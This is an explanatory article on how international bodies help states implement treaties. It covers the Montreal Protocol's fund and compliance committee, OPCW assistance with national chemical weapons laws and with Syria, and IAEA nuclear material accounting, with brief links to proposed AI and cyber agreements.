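# International technical support for states carrying out AI and cyber agreements

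## Why treaties come with technical help

International technical support for treaties helps governments carry out their treaty commitments at home. It includes help with drafting laws, training officials and finding money, and in some fields it accompanies inspections. A *state party* is a country legally bound by a treaty. Its *national implementation* is the laws, regulations, agencies and enforcement it uses to carry out the treaty. A technical secretariat and a national authority usually share the work. The *technical secretariat* is the treaty body's permanent expert staff, separate from the member states that make the body's decisions. The *national authority* is the government office that manages a state's treaty obligations and deals with the secretariat.

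Some treaties require little technical help. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states test nuclear weapons, so a government complies by not testing, which even the poorest government can do. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide is harder to carry out because power stations and drivers produce the gas, and the government that signed has to change what they do.

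### From a ban to a prosecution

One example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required developed countries to stop consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard fluid in refrigerators, by 1996. But private firms import most refrigerant, and a treaty between states does not by itself give a customs officer the right to seize a firm's cargo.

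So parliament has to make it an offence to import CFCs without permission. Some countries write the treaty into their law. The Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)*, for example, include the Protocol's text as a schedule. An agency then issues licences for trade that remains lawful, such as trade in recycled material. At the port, an inspector compares the cylinder with the licence, which takes training and a way of testing the gas. If the two do not match, a prosecutor needs evidence that will stand up in court and a penalty larger than the smuggler's profit. Each step depends on the one before it, since the inspector cannot tell a legal cylinder from an illegal one without the licence, and the prosecutor cannot bring a charge unless the law makes the import an offence.

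Rich countries have trouble with this too. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996) reports that US customs officers found importers using false papers to pass off new chemicals as recycled ones, and that the controls had made some of these chemicals as valuable as illegal drugs. Chayes and Chayes point to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany even though both governments had export controls and good reason to enforce them.

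### Advice, capacity-building and verification

Outside bodies can step in at several points along that chain, and what they learn about the state depends on where they do it.

Advice mostly means *legislative assistance*, help with drafting or reviewing the laws a treaty requires. A lawyer in the secretariat compares the bill with the treaty and sends back comments or model clauses. The secretariat learns what the law says and what it leaves out, much of which anyone could find in the official gazette. The state risks little beyond a written record that it has missed an obligation.

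*Capacity-building* is longer-term work to give a state the staff, skills and institutions it lacks. A trainer who spends two years with a customs service learns which posts are empty and which ports nobody checks, information far more sensitive than the text of a bill. The state also comes to rely on money that a donor can stop. Some bodies only do *matchmaking*, passing a state's request to donors instead of supplying help themselves. In that case, the donor government rather than the matchmaking body learns these details about the customs service.

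*Verification* means that others use inspection, measurement or records to check whether a state keeps its obligations and whether its declarations are true. A *declaration* is the state's formal report of its relevant activities, sites or materials. Inspectors may see things the state would rather hide, including commercial and military secrets unrelated to any breach. If they find a breach, the state faces public blame and perhaps sanctions.

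Advice and capacity-building are both forms of *compliance assistance*, which is advice, training, money or equipment that helps a willing state meet its obligations. Willingness matters because a state that asks for help with its licence register is admitting that the register is bad. An organisation that both helps and inspects, as the chemical weapons secretariat does, has to decide whether its helpers should tell its inspectors about such admissions. If they do, the next government will not disclose its problems, but if they don't, the organisation may be withholding knowledge of a breach.

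### Do states break treaties because they cannot comply, or because cheating pays?

Whether assistance is the right response to a breach depends on why states breach treaties. Chayes and Chayes argue that states rarely do so deliberately and that most apparent breaches have other causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so two governments can interpret it differently in good faith. Many states lack the scientific, administrative or financial means to do what they agreed to do. Social and economic change also takes years, so an early assessment makes a state look less compliant than it is. On this "managerial" view, a breach is a problem to resolve with the state concerned through consultation and assistance, and punishment is costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

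Evidence that some states lack the capacity to comply with a treaty comes from the ozone treaty. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the member states had fully met the duty to report their yearly CFC consumption. An expert group found that most of the states that failed to report were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.

Chayes and Chayes also do not think a treaty needs perfect obedience. Traffic on American interstate highways runs perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police tolerate it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its missile-defence treaty with the United States allowed such radars only on the edge of national territory. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the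 Soviet Union eventually agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance with treaties. They adopt a tendency to comply as a working assumption because it is useful to anyone trying to improve compliance.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied three years later in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but they think this mainly reflects which treaties states choose to sign. They compare it to a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in the district that cut rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier music. States, they argue, likewise avoid treaties they expect to break. The important measure is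 therefore a treaty's *depth of cooperation*, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

They support this with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to cut it. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more, for a while, by cheating. The agreement holds only if retaliation would cost the cheat at least as much as the cheating brought in. In symbols:

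G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

G is the one-off gain from cheating, L the loss in each period of retaliation, T the number of such periods, and δ the weight a government puts on the next period's benefits compared with this one's. With δ at 0.95, as in the example, the bracket is about 1.85 for two periods of retaliation and 19 for retaliation that never ends. As the agreed cut gets deeper, G grows faster than L. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even endless retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the assumed payoffs and are not estimates for real tariffs, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier penalties.

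Capable states have sometimes broken clear treaty rules. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000, a breach that training would not have prevented. European governments subsidised oilseed growers against world trade rules because farmers wanted the money. Limits on oil tankers' discharges at sea had little success from 1954 to 1978, when actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required ships to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day.

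High compliance figures cannot settle the argument, since both sides predict them. The managerial view is strengthened if breaches cluster in states with weak administrations and stop once help arrives, without any threat, or if governments in difficulty come forward on their own. It is weakened if the offenders are well-run states that stand to gain by cheating, or if compliance falls as a treaty becomes more demanding and recovers only when penalties rise. The tanker case does not clearly support either view, because the new rule made breaches both easier to detect and easier to punish. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

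### The ozone treaty: money with conditions

Both camps have used the Montreal Protocol as evidence. Downs and colleagues call it shallow because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification and polluters were ready to make them anyway. That criticism is fair for the 1987 text, which set a target of a 50 per cent cut by 2000, but less convincing for what followed. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC consumption, and they later added many other chemicals. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. Poor countries could hardly have been expected to do their share unaided, and the parties helped them.

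Since 1991, the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has paid for projects, technical guidance and capacity-building in developing countries. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Protocol was the first treaty whose parties committed to giving significant help with the *incremental costs* of compliance, the extra expense a country faces because of the treaty. The parties set the Fund's budget every three years. It rose from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026, and the twelve budgets through 2026 total about $6.2 billion. Much of the recent money goes toward phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that the parties brought under the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 91 countries have first-stage plans, with $174.5 million in funding, and that almost all parties to the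 amendment have met their first targets.

The Implementation Committee, which works alongside the Fund, is a group of ten states that the parties elect for two-year terms. Under the rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), another party can start a case by complaining, the secretariat can raise a problem it notices while preparing its reports, or a state can report that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. The committee looks for the causes and recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties, which decides. It may gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and it must protect information it receives in confidence. It also exchanges information with the Fund's executive committee, so the people who control the money learn of a country's difficulties. The possible responses, listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, range from assistance,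 through formal cautions, to the suspension of rights under the treaty, including those concerning trade and access to finance.

Victor followed the committee's work up to the end of 1995, by which time it had called in governments in 16 cases of persistent failure to report data. Four did not cooperate, while half of those called brought figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. Mauritania held out longer, but supplied its data within days after the committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to the Fund's money. Russia had also not answered repeated requests, even for estimates. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the parties that they were about to miss their deadlines for phasing out the chemicals. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund, agreed to pay for the work in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, but only once the committee had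 approved each country's plan. The committee would not approve Russia's plan without the missing data, which Russia then supplied.

This evidence gives each camp some support. Every case about the phase-out itself was raised by the state that was struggling to comply, as expected under the managerial account, and many of the governments that failed to report had difficulty collecting figures. But Victor finds no case in which publicity alone changed a government's behaviour much, and sees the committee's direct influence only where compliance was fairly easy. Mauritania and Russia acted when funding depended on it. The parties could in effect use the loss of aid as a penalty only because they had offered aid first. This leverage was also narrow, because at that time a developing country could lose its funding for failing to supply its initial baseline data, but not for late or incomplete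 annual reports.

The system still works much as designed, but under some strain. In November 2025 the parties adopted all nine decisions that the committee had proposed, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported. But they could not agree on who should sit on the committee in 2026, and the Ozone Secretariat (2026) had to convene an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok that July to settle the membership. Money is also tighter. Before the talks on the 2027–2029 budget, the treaty's expert panel estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties settled on $695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat calls adequate but which is a little over half of the panel's lowest figure. Of that sum, $335 million is unspent money carried over.

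Verification is the weaker part. States report their own numbers, and for one gas, HFC-23, atmospheric measurements do not match the emissions governments declare. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged states to share measurements voluntarily, but they failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. A committee that relies on declarations can press a government that sends none, as it did with Mauritania, but it has much less evidence to act on when a government submits a wrong declaration on time.

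Agreements on AI and cyber security take several legal forms, and the need for help varies with the form. Governments have written binding treaties on cybercrime and, in broader terms, on AI. A state that joins a cybercrime treaty has to create offences and train investigators, much as it would to stop refrigerant smuggling. Governments have also agreed on voluntary norms for their own conduct in cyberspace, and each decides what carrying them out involves. Proposals for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, range from a binding treaty open to every country to a club of states that accept strict rules in return for membership. Downs and colleagues give one reason to prefer a club, which is that a small group may be able to set and enforce more demanding commitments than a large one. Many of these proposals rely on a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation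 used to train a model above which a rule applies. Such a rule would require major changes from the few states whose companies train models of that size. Most other countries would give up almost nothing at first, but they would still need laws, licensing and inspectors in place before anyone built a large data centre on their territory.

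## The chemical weapons secretariat and national laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires almost every country to pass national laws. Each of its 193 states parties must outlaw making chemical weapons, although many have never owned any and have hardly any chemical industry. The treaty took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. All members meet once a year in the Conference of the States Parties, and an Executive Council of 41 members takes decisions between those meetings. The Technical Secretariat, under a director-general, does the daily work. It helps governments write their laws and also inspects chemical plants, whereas the biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate.

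Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Each state must also name a national authority and tell the OPCW what measures it has taken. These duties matter even in a country without chemical plants, because a trafficker could ship weapons ingredients through its port or one of its citizens could work for a weapons programme abroad.

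### Seven measures for everyone, and more for industry

In 2013 the members agreed on seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plants to declare. One of them concerns trade in the chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or *schedules*. Schedule 1 covers substances with few uses outside weapons, such as the nerve agent VX and the poison ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used as weapons or to make them, but also have some industrial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

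The OPCW secretariat's annual *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the number of states that had reported each measure in full by 31 July 2025.

| Initial measure | What the law has to do | States reporting it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Define "chemical weapon", "toxic chemical", "precursor" and "purposes not prohibited" as the treaty does | 139 to 148, depending on the term |
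| Control of chemicals | Limit toxic chemicals to lawful purposes and make traders report imports and exports of scheduled chemicals | 133 to 136, depending on the schedule |
| Prohibitions | Forbid people and companies what the treaty forbids states | 153 for the weapons ban, 140 for the rules on scheduled chemicals |
| Penalties | Punish breaches of those prohibitions | 150 and 139 respectively |
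| Reach abroad | Apply the criminal law to the state's own nationals anywhere in the world | 132 |
| Power to make regulations | Let ministries issue detailed rules under the law | 142 |
| National authority | Set up or name the office that deals with the OPCW | 192 (all but Somalia) |

Far more states have banned chemical weapons than have passed the full set of implementing laws. A country with only the ban and its penalties can prosecute someone it catches making sarin, but without the reporting rules it cannot say how much of a sarin ingredient crossed its border last year.

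States with chemical plants to declare need additional measures. Their laws must require companies to supply the information for the state's first declaration to the OPCW and for later updates. This covers both plants that handle scheduled chemicals and "other chemical production facilities", which make unscheduled organic chemicals. Any plant that makes Schedule 1 chemicals needs a licence. Companies must report how much they produce of the chemicals on each schedule and, for Schedule 2, how much they process and consume. The law must also protect confidential information, give OPCW inspectors access and require plant staff to help them. By the secretariat's count, 126 states have adopted at least one of these measures, including some that have reported no such plants.

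How a country writes the schedules into its law affects whether the law stays current when the schedules change. In November 2019 the members changed Schedule 1, adding among other things the Novichok nerve agents, the type used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. The change took effect in June 2020. The new entries could apply automatically where a national law simply refers to the treaty's list, but countries that had copied the list into an act, a regulation or an export control list had to amend the copy. Five years later, 82 states had made the change or had not needed to, and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had not acted or had not told the secretariat.

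### From a deadline to tailored help

By 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, most members still lacked a full set of laws. That October, the Conference adopted an action plan that told members to pass the necessary laws by November 2005, and asked them to send the secretariat the full texts and to help one another. Many members missed the deadline. The Conference adopted further decisions on these laws in 2004, 2005, 2007, 2008 and 2009. The 2009 decision asked the secretariat to report every year on each state's progress and encouraged it to tailor its help to each state's needs.

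By 2013 the members considered their old way of measuring progress "obsolete and ineffective". The seven initial measures replaced it, and separated what every state needs from what only states with a chemical industry need. The secretariat could then tell a small island state that it lacked, for example, two clauses on exports, instead of offering it the same package as a country with hundreds of chemical plants.

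Under the new criteria, the number of states with all seven measures rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025. The OPCW says the criteria helped, but the totals cannot show how many of those states would have passed their laws anyway.

### One bill on its way to parliament

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, joined the treaty in 2004 but still had no law to carry it out in July 2025. Its recent dealings with the secretariat show several of the steps from a questionnaire to an act of parliament, and other countries' experience shows the rest.

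The secretariat sends members a questionnaire once a year. On 17 March 2025 it sent every member a diplomatic note with two forms, one for the initial measures and one for the additional measures. The Marshall Islands replied, and the secretariat's records show that the country was preparing a bill but had not passed an act.

A government can work out what its bill should contain by following the OPCW's *National Implementation Framework*, a guide that the secretariat will help it use. The national authority starts with the country's circumstances, such as which toxic chemicals it holds and which pass through its ports. It then lists the bodies that must act, from customs and the fire service to laboratories and chemical firms. Next it compares existing law with a checklist of treaty obligations and asks practical questions, such as whether customs officers have the legal power to enforce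 the rules on chemical trade. It turns the gaps into a two- or three-year action plan that gives each task a responsible agency, a budget and a date. If the government shares the plan, the secretariat can use it to design training.

The secretariat supplies sample clauses for the bill, and its lawyers review the draft provision by provision. In the year to July 2025, they reviewed texts from six states and answered questions about drafts from two more. They also held review forums for Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe, where national officials went through the comments with them and agreed on what to revise.

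The Marshall Islands had got past that stage by July 2025, when it sent a delegation to The Hague under the Influential Visitors Programme, which the secretariat runs for states that are close to adopting a law. The delegation included three members of the Marshallese parliament, which has only 33 seats. They asked the secretariat their remaining questions about the bill and presented a road map for adopting it, and the delegation promised to pursue the bill at home. The visit was for people who can get a bill onto the parliamentary agenda, which a legal adviser in a ministry usually cannot do.

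Through mentoring, one country's national authority advises another's. That year, India's authority exchanged visits with Kenya's, Malaysia's with Sri Lanka's, and the United States' with Guatemala's. Kenya had a draft law but had not enacted it, and Guatemala had only some of the seven measures. Sri Lanka already had all seven, but mentors also advise on running the office, receiving inspectors and controlling trade. The OPCW expects these visits to bring noticeable progress but has not published a measure of their results.

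### Why the remaining laws do not pass

As of 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 states parties had reported some implementing law; 130 had all seven initial measures and 36 had only some. The other 27 had reported no law. Africa was furthest behind, with 27 of its 52 members lacking the full set, while all 23 members in Eastern Europe had it.

Of the 27 states without a law, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea have told the secretariat that a bill is in preparation. Some of these bills have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs to start again. The OPCW attributes the delays to more pressing government business, elections that bring in ministers who need persuading from the beginning, ministries that do not coordinate, and officials who leave without handing over their files. Only a few states report that they lack the expertise to write a bill.

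Neither side of the argument about why states break treaties quite accounts for this. A government without chemical weapons gains nothing by leaving the law unwritten, so it is not cheating, and some such governments are able to write it. Iceland could surely draft the missing clauses, but it has only some of the seven measures, as do Andorra and San Marino. The secretariat describes the problem in these three countries as one of priorities. It has therefore put more effort into persuasion. In April 2025 it brought together 23 African states without full laws for a conference that included role-play. Delegates worked through scenarios showing why a prosecutor would need the law, and practised answering colleagues who thought it unnecessary.

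Progress is slow. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of states with any law rose from 164 to 166, and the number with all seven measures rose from 128 to 130. The average yearly increases since 2013 are also close to two. At two states a year, the 27 states without a law would all have one by about 2039, and the 63 with missing or incomplete laws would all finish by about 2057. It could take longer, because the remaining states have not completed their laws despite two decades of reminders and offers of help.

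Better paperwork may also explain part of the annual rise. In 2025 the secretariat moved two states, the Philippines and Samoa, into the complete group after considering their latest submissions and reviewing what it knew of their laws. It attributes Samoa's reclassification to better communication with Pacific governments.

Only nine of the 27 states without a law answered the 2025 questionnaire: the Bahamas, Eswatini, Kenya, Libya, Malawi, the Marshall Islands, Niger, Sierra Leone and Tuvalu. The secretariat reviews a bill only when a government asks, so governments that do not reply get little help from the secretariat's lawyers. Some of the states that did not answer are reached through conferences.

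### Checking what governments report about themselves

All these figures are based on governments' own reports. Some governments have told the secretariat that they lack a full overview of their own laws on chemical weapons, often because ministries do not tell the national authority when they issue new rules. In 2025 some states reported fewer measures than they had before. The secretariat contacted them, and some corrected their forms. The secretariat attributed the errors partly to poor record-keeping.

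An online form, introduced in 2020, makes such slips easier to find because officials can see what their country reported in earlier years. About 40 per cent of the 2025 replies came through it. The secretariat also asks for the laws themselves, and 159 states have sent at least some of the texts. Its lawyers can then assess cases that are unclear from a ticked box alone. For instance, a general penal code may ban chemical weapons without defining "precursor". The secretariat looks for a clause that adopts the treaty's definitions and, if there is none, asks the government how its courts would interpret the term.

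These corrections work best for states that reply. The number of replies has grown from 53 in 2014 to 136 in 2025, but when a state does not reply, the secretariat generally leaves its old entry in place. Kiribati and Niue are among the 130 states listed as complete, although their last updates were in 2010, three years before the current criteria existed. Equatorial Guinea, whose last update was in 2007, is still listed as having a bill under development.

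Some of the secretariat's published totals are inconsistent. It records 159 states with full rules for the first declaration of industrial plants, but only 126 with any of the additional measures, which include those rules. For 2013 it recorded 177 states with such rules, when only 142 had any implementing law. The secretariat probably counts something looser than a law in its figures for first declarations.

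Even an accurate entry describes only the text of the law. The seven measures do not cover how many customs officers can recognise a scheduled chemical or whether anyone has been prosecuted, so a state can meet all seven without checking any cargo. They also concern what a government forbids its citizens to do, and its army may act differently. Sudan is one of the 130 states listed as having all seven measures, and in March 2026 the OPCW's director-general described allegations of chemical weapons use in its civil war as a serious concern.

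### Advice and inspection in one secretariat

The secretariat that reviews these laws also relies on them when it inspects. In 2025 its inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026): 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2, 10 Schedule 3 and 130 other chemical plants. The secretariat planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. But Fernando Arias, then director-general, warned in March 2026 that travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

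Inspectors choose among plants that governments have declared, and a government can declare a private plant only if it can make the owner report. Inspectors also depend on national law for the right to enter. Better declarations from one country help to check those of others. If one state declares that it exported 50 tonnes of a scheduled chemical and the buyer's state declares that it imported 20, the secretariat can ask both about the difference. Training a customs service can therefore expose a false declaration by a trading partner.

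The OPCW does not hide from its inspectors, or from anyone else, what its assistance staff learn about national laws. Its annual report names every state and gives the status of its laws, so a government that admits to a missing law reveals nothing secret. Admitting to an undeclared stock of nerve agent would have far more serious consequences.

Assistance can also come close to investigation. Ukraine asked the secretariat for help, and it has made three "technical assistance visits" to the country. Its experts confirmed that several samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW published the reports at Ukraine's request. The experts did not name who had used the gas. The members have given the secretariat a standing task of identifying perpetrators only for Syria. On Sudan, Arias told the Executive Council that no state had made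 a sufficiently substantiated request and that the secretariat could not act on its own initiative.

The secretariat funds both advice and inspection from the same strained finances. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it held 36 capacity-building events, and its annual meeting of national authorities drew officials from 141 states. But late payments by members in 2025 forced it to take €3 million from its reserve.

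New technology adds to what the staff need to know. In December 2024 the director-general set up a temporary working group on AI under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. By March 2026 the group had produced a report, which the board still had to adopt and the director-general had to endorse. The report covers automated laboratories, data reliability, AI governance, and the use of AI to predict molecular properties and to train staff. Meanwhile, the secretariat had begun using an AI-supported system that searches scientific papers, patents and news for technology its inspectors might use.

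### Syria before and after 2024

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, soon after the chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Euronews reports in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) that Syria, under pressure from Russia and the United States, agreed to give up its weapons to avoid air strikes. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. Koblentz writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stock by 2014, but Assad went on using chemical weapons.

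From 2014 the secretariat pressed Syria about gaps in its declaration. It identified 26 issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might have left out. By March 2026 only seven were settled. The secretariat usually responds to a bad declaration by asking questions and explaining what is missing, which works if officials have made mistakes or lost their records. Assad's officials were withholding information, so they had no reason to give useful answers. The inspectors could establish that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find weapons the government was hiding.

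Punishing Syria did not produce disclosure either. In 2021 the members suspended its voting rights over its repeated use of toxic gas, the first time they had done this to any member, Newsday reported. The sites opened to inspectors only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

The new government was willing to finish the job but told the other members that it lacked the resources and expertise to do so alone, and the secretariat agreed. The government had only a draft implementing law in July 2025, and it set up a new national authority that October. Between March 2025 and March 2026 the secretariat visited 20 of the more than 100 locations that may have had some part in the old programme. It collected about 6,000 documents on these visits, and the national authority handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages.

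Suspected chemical weapons can go missing even when a government cooperates, as happened at a military base near Aleppo. In August 2025 weapons experts from the Assad period told the secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders there that might count as chemical weapons. The area was too unsafe for an immediate visit, so the secretariat advised the national authority to guard the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard the inspectors found parts that may have come from the cylinders. The secretariat reported the loss to all members within a week, as the Executive Council's decision when Syria joined required, so a government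 receiving help under such a rule cannot expect its mistakes to stay private.

In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). Syria added the finds to its declaration on 15 June, and the Executive Council restored its voting rights by consensus on 9 July. DW reported that the proposal had 67 co-sponsors. The Syrian human rights group SNHR pointed out that the 2021 decision allowed this only after the director-general confirmed that Syria had completed every required step, and that 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The Council in effect rewarded Syria's changed conduct before the work was complete.

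In August the secretariat verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to a report by Syria's state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). In early November a team found what it believed was equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Work at the remaining sites will require money as well as access, and Koblentz warned in October that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

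## The nuclear agency and national accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, also helps states and inspects them. Its inspectors depend on national officials even more than the chemical weapons inspectors do. They have to establish whether a country still has all the uranium and plutonium it should have, which they can do only if someone in the country keeps a reliable count.

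Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept *safeguards*, the checks the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each country enters into a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, which requires the country to maintain a "state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material". In practice this means a law, a national authority that can give orders to reactor operators and other holders of material, and accounting records at each site. The agency's checks depend "to a large extent" on how well these systems work, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

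### From the fuel store to Vienna

The national authority and the IAEA first divide the country's nuclear sites into *material balance areas*. In each area, the operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves and determine how much is inside. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, most sites need only one area, but a large reprocessing plant may need several, and a country can group small users into one. The IAEA and the state also agree on *key measurement points*, such as a storage vault, where staff can weigh or sample the material.

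The operator records material in batches and notes every delivery, shipment and loss. It keeps its own record of movements within an area but reports anything that crosses the boundary to the national authority. The authority must forward that report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. At agreed intervals the operator also counts everything in the area, and the authority has 30 days to report the result. A country with a new safeguards agreement must report its entire stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.

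IAEA inspectors then compare the site's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratory analysis. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency also matches one country's reported shipments with another's reported receipts, much as the chemical weapons secretariat compares trade figures. If the shipper reports that a drum holds 100 kg of uranium oxide and the receiver measures 95 kg, the receiver has to report the difference.

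### Three missing kilograms

At the end of each period, the operator works out how much material is unaccounted for in each area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Imagine a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg, ships out 790 kg and finds 127 kg at the year-end count:

120 + 800 − 790 − 127 = 3 kg

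The usual measure is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, so the missing amount is less than half a significant quantity.

The missing 3 kg was not necessarily stolen. Where material comes in items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, the balance should be zero, and any other result means something has gone wrong, if only in the bookkeeping. But this plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder, and its staff estimate the amounts from samples and volumes, so some discrepancy is normal. For plants of this type, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent, which is 8 kg on a yearly throughput of 800 kg. Even if nobody took any material, the balance would fall between a shortage of 8 kg and a surplus of 8 kg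 in only about two-thirds of years.

The expected error is therefore as large as the amount the inspectors most want to detect. Suppose they raise an alarm only when more than 13 kg appears to be missing, which would happen by chance in about one in twenty years without theft. A theft of 8 kg over the year would then set off the alarm only about one time in four. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the theft would have to reach about 26 kg, more than three significant quantities. At a plant handling 80 kg a year, by contrast, the expected error is only 0.8 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would be unmistakable.

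The 1 per cent figure dates from the 1970s, and a well-run modern plant may do better. But detecting a loss gets harder as plants get larger. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*. An older study from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that inspectors at a plant handling 1,500 kg a year could detect slow theft only if the designers had built in features to help them. Plants handling 8,000 kg or more would need further measures. The IAEA therefore supplements the yearly balance with interim inventories, seals, cameras and unattended instruments, and it helps run an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan.

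A government or operator can also falsify its records, for instance by overstating how much material left as waste. It can put dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, or borrow material from another site for an inspection. These tricks are harder when the agency can check an entry against another site's records and the agency's own measurements.

### Material outside the books

Even perfect accounts cover only the material that a government has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement and still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1993 the agency began work on wider powers, which led in 1997 to a model text for the *Additional Protocol*, an agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that joins must give inspectors access to more places and report more, including the location and capacity of its uranium mines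 and any exports of more than ten tonnes of uranium a year for non-nuclear purposes.

When a state has both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. With only a safeguards agreement, it can vouch for declared material but cannot give credible assurance that no other material exists. By 30 June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Bringing the Protocol into force does not automatically lead to the broader conclusion. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states had that conclusion and that the agency was still evaluating another 63.

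All of this depends on the government continuing to report and to open its sites. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, that Iran still allowed access to facilities undamaged by the attacks of June 2025 but had not provided the reports or access that its agreement required for the rest. The agency could not verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared earlier, and for 2025 it drew no conclusion about the material at several Iranian sites. It also could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material, because the war with Russia kept inspectors away even though Ukraine was cooperating. The agency did not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine either, but it still drew the narrower one. Training would not have enabled the agency to verify the material it could not check in either country.

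### Countries with almost nothing to count

Many countries have no reactor and only tiny amounts of nuclear material. They can sign a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends most of the routine duties in the safeguards agreement. The original version suspended even the state's duty to send an initial report and the agency's right to inspect, so the IAEA had to assume that the country had almost no nuclear material without seeing a list of what it held.

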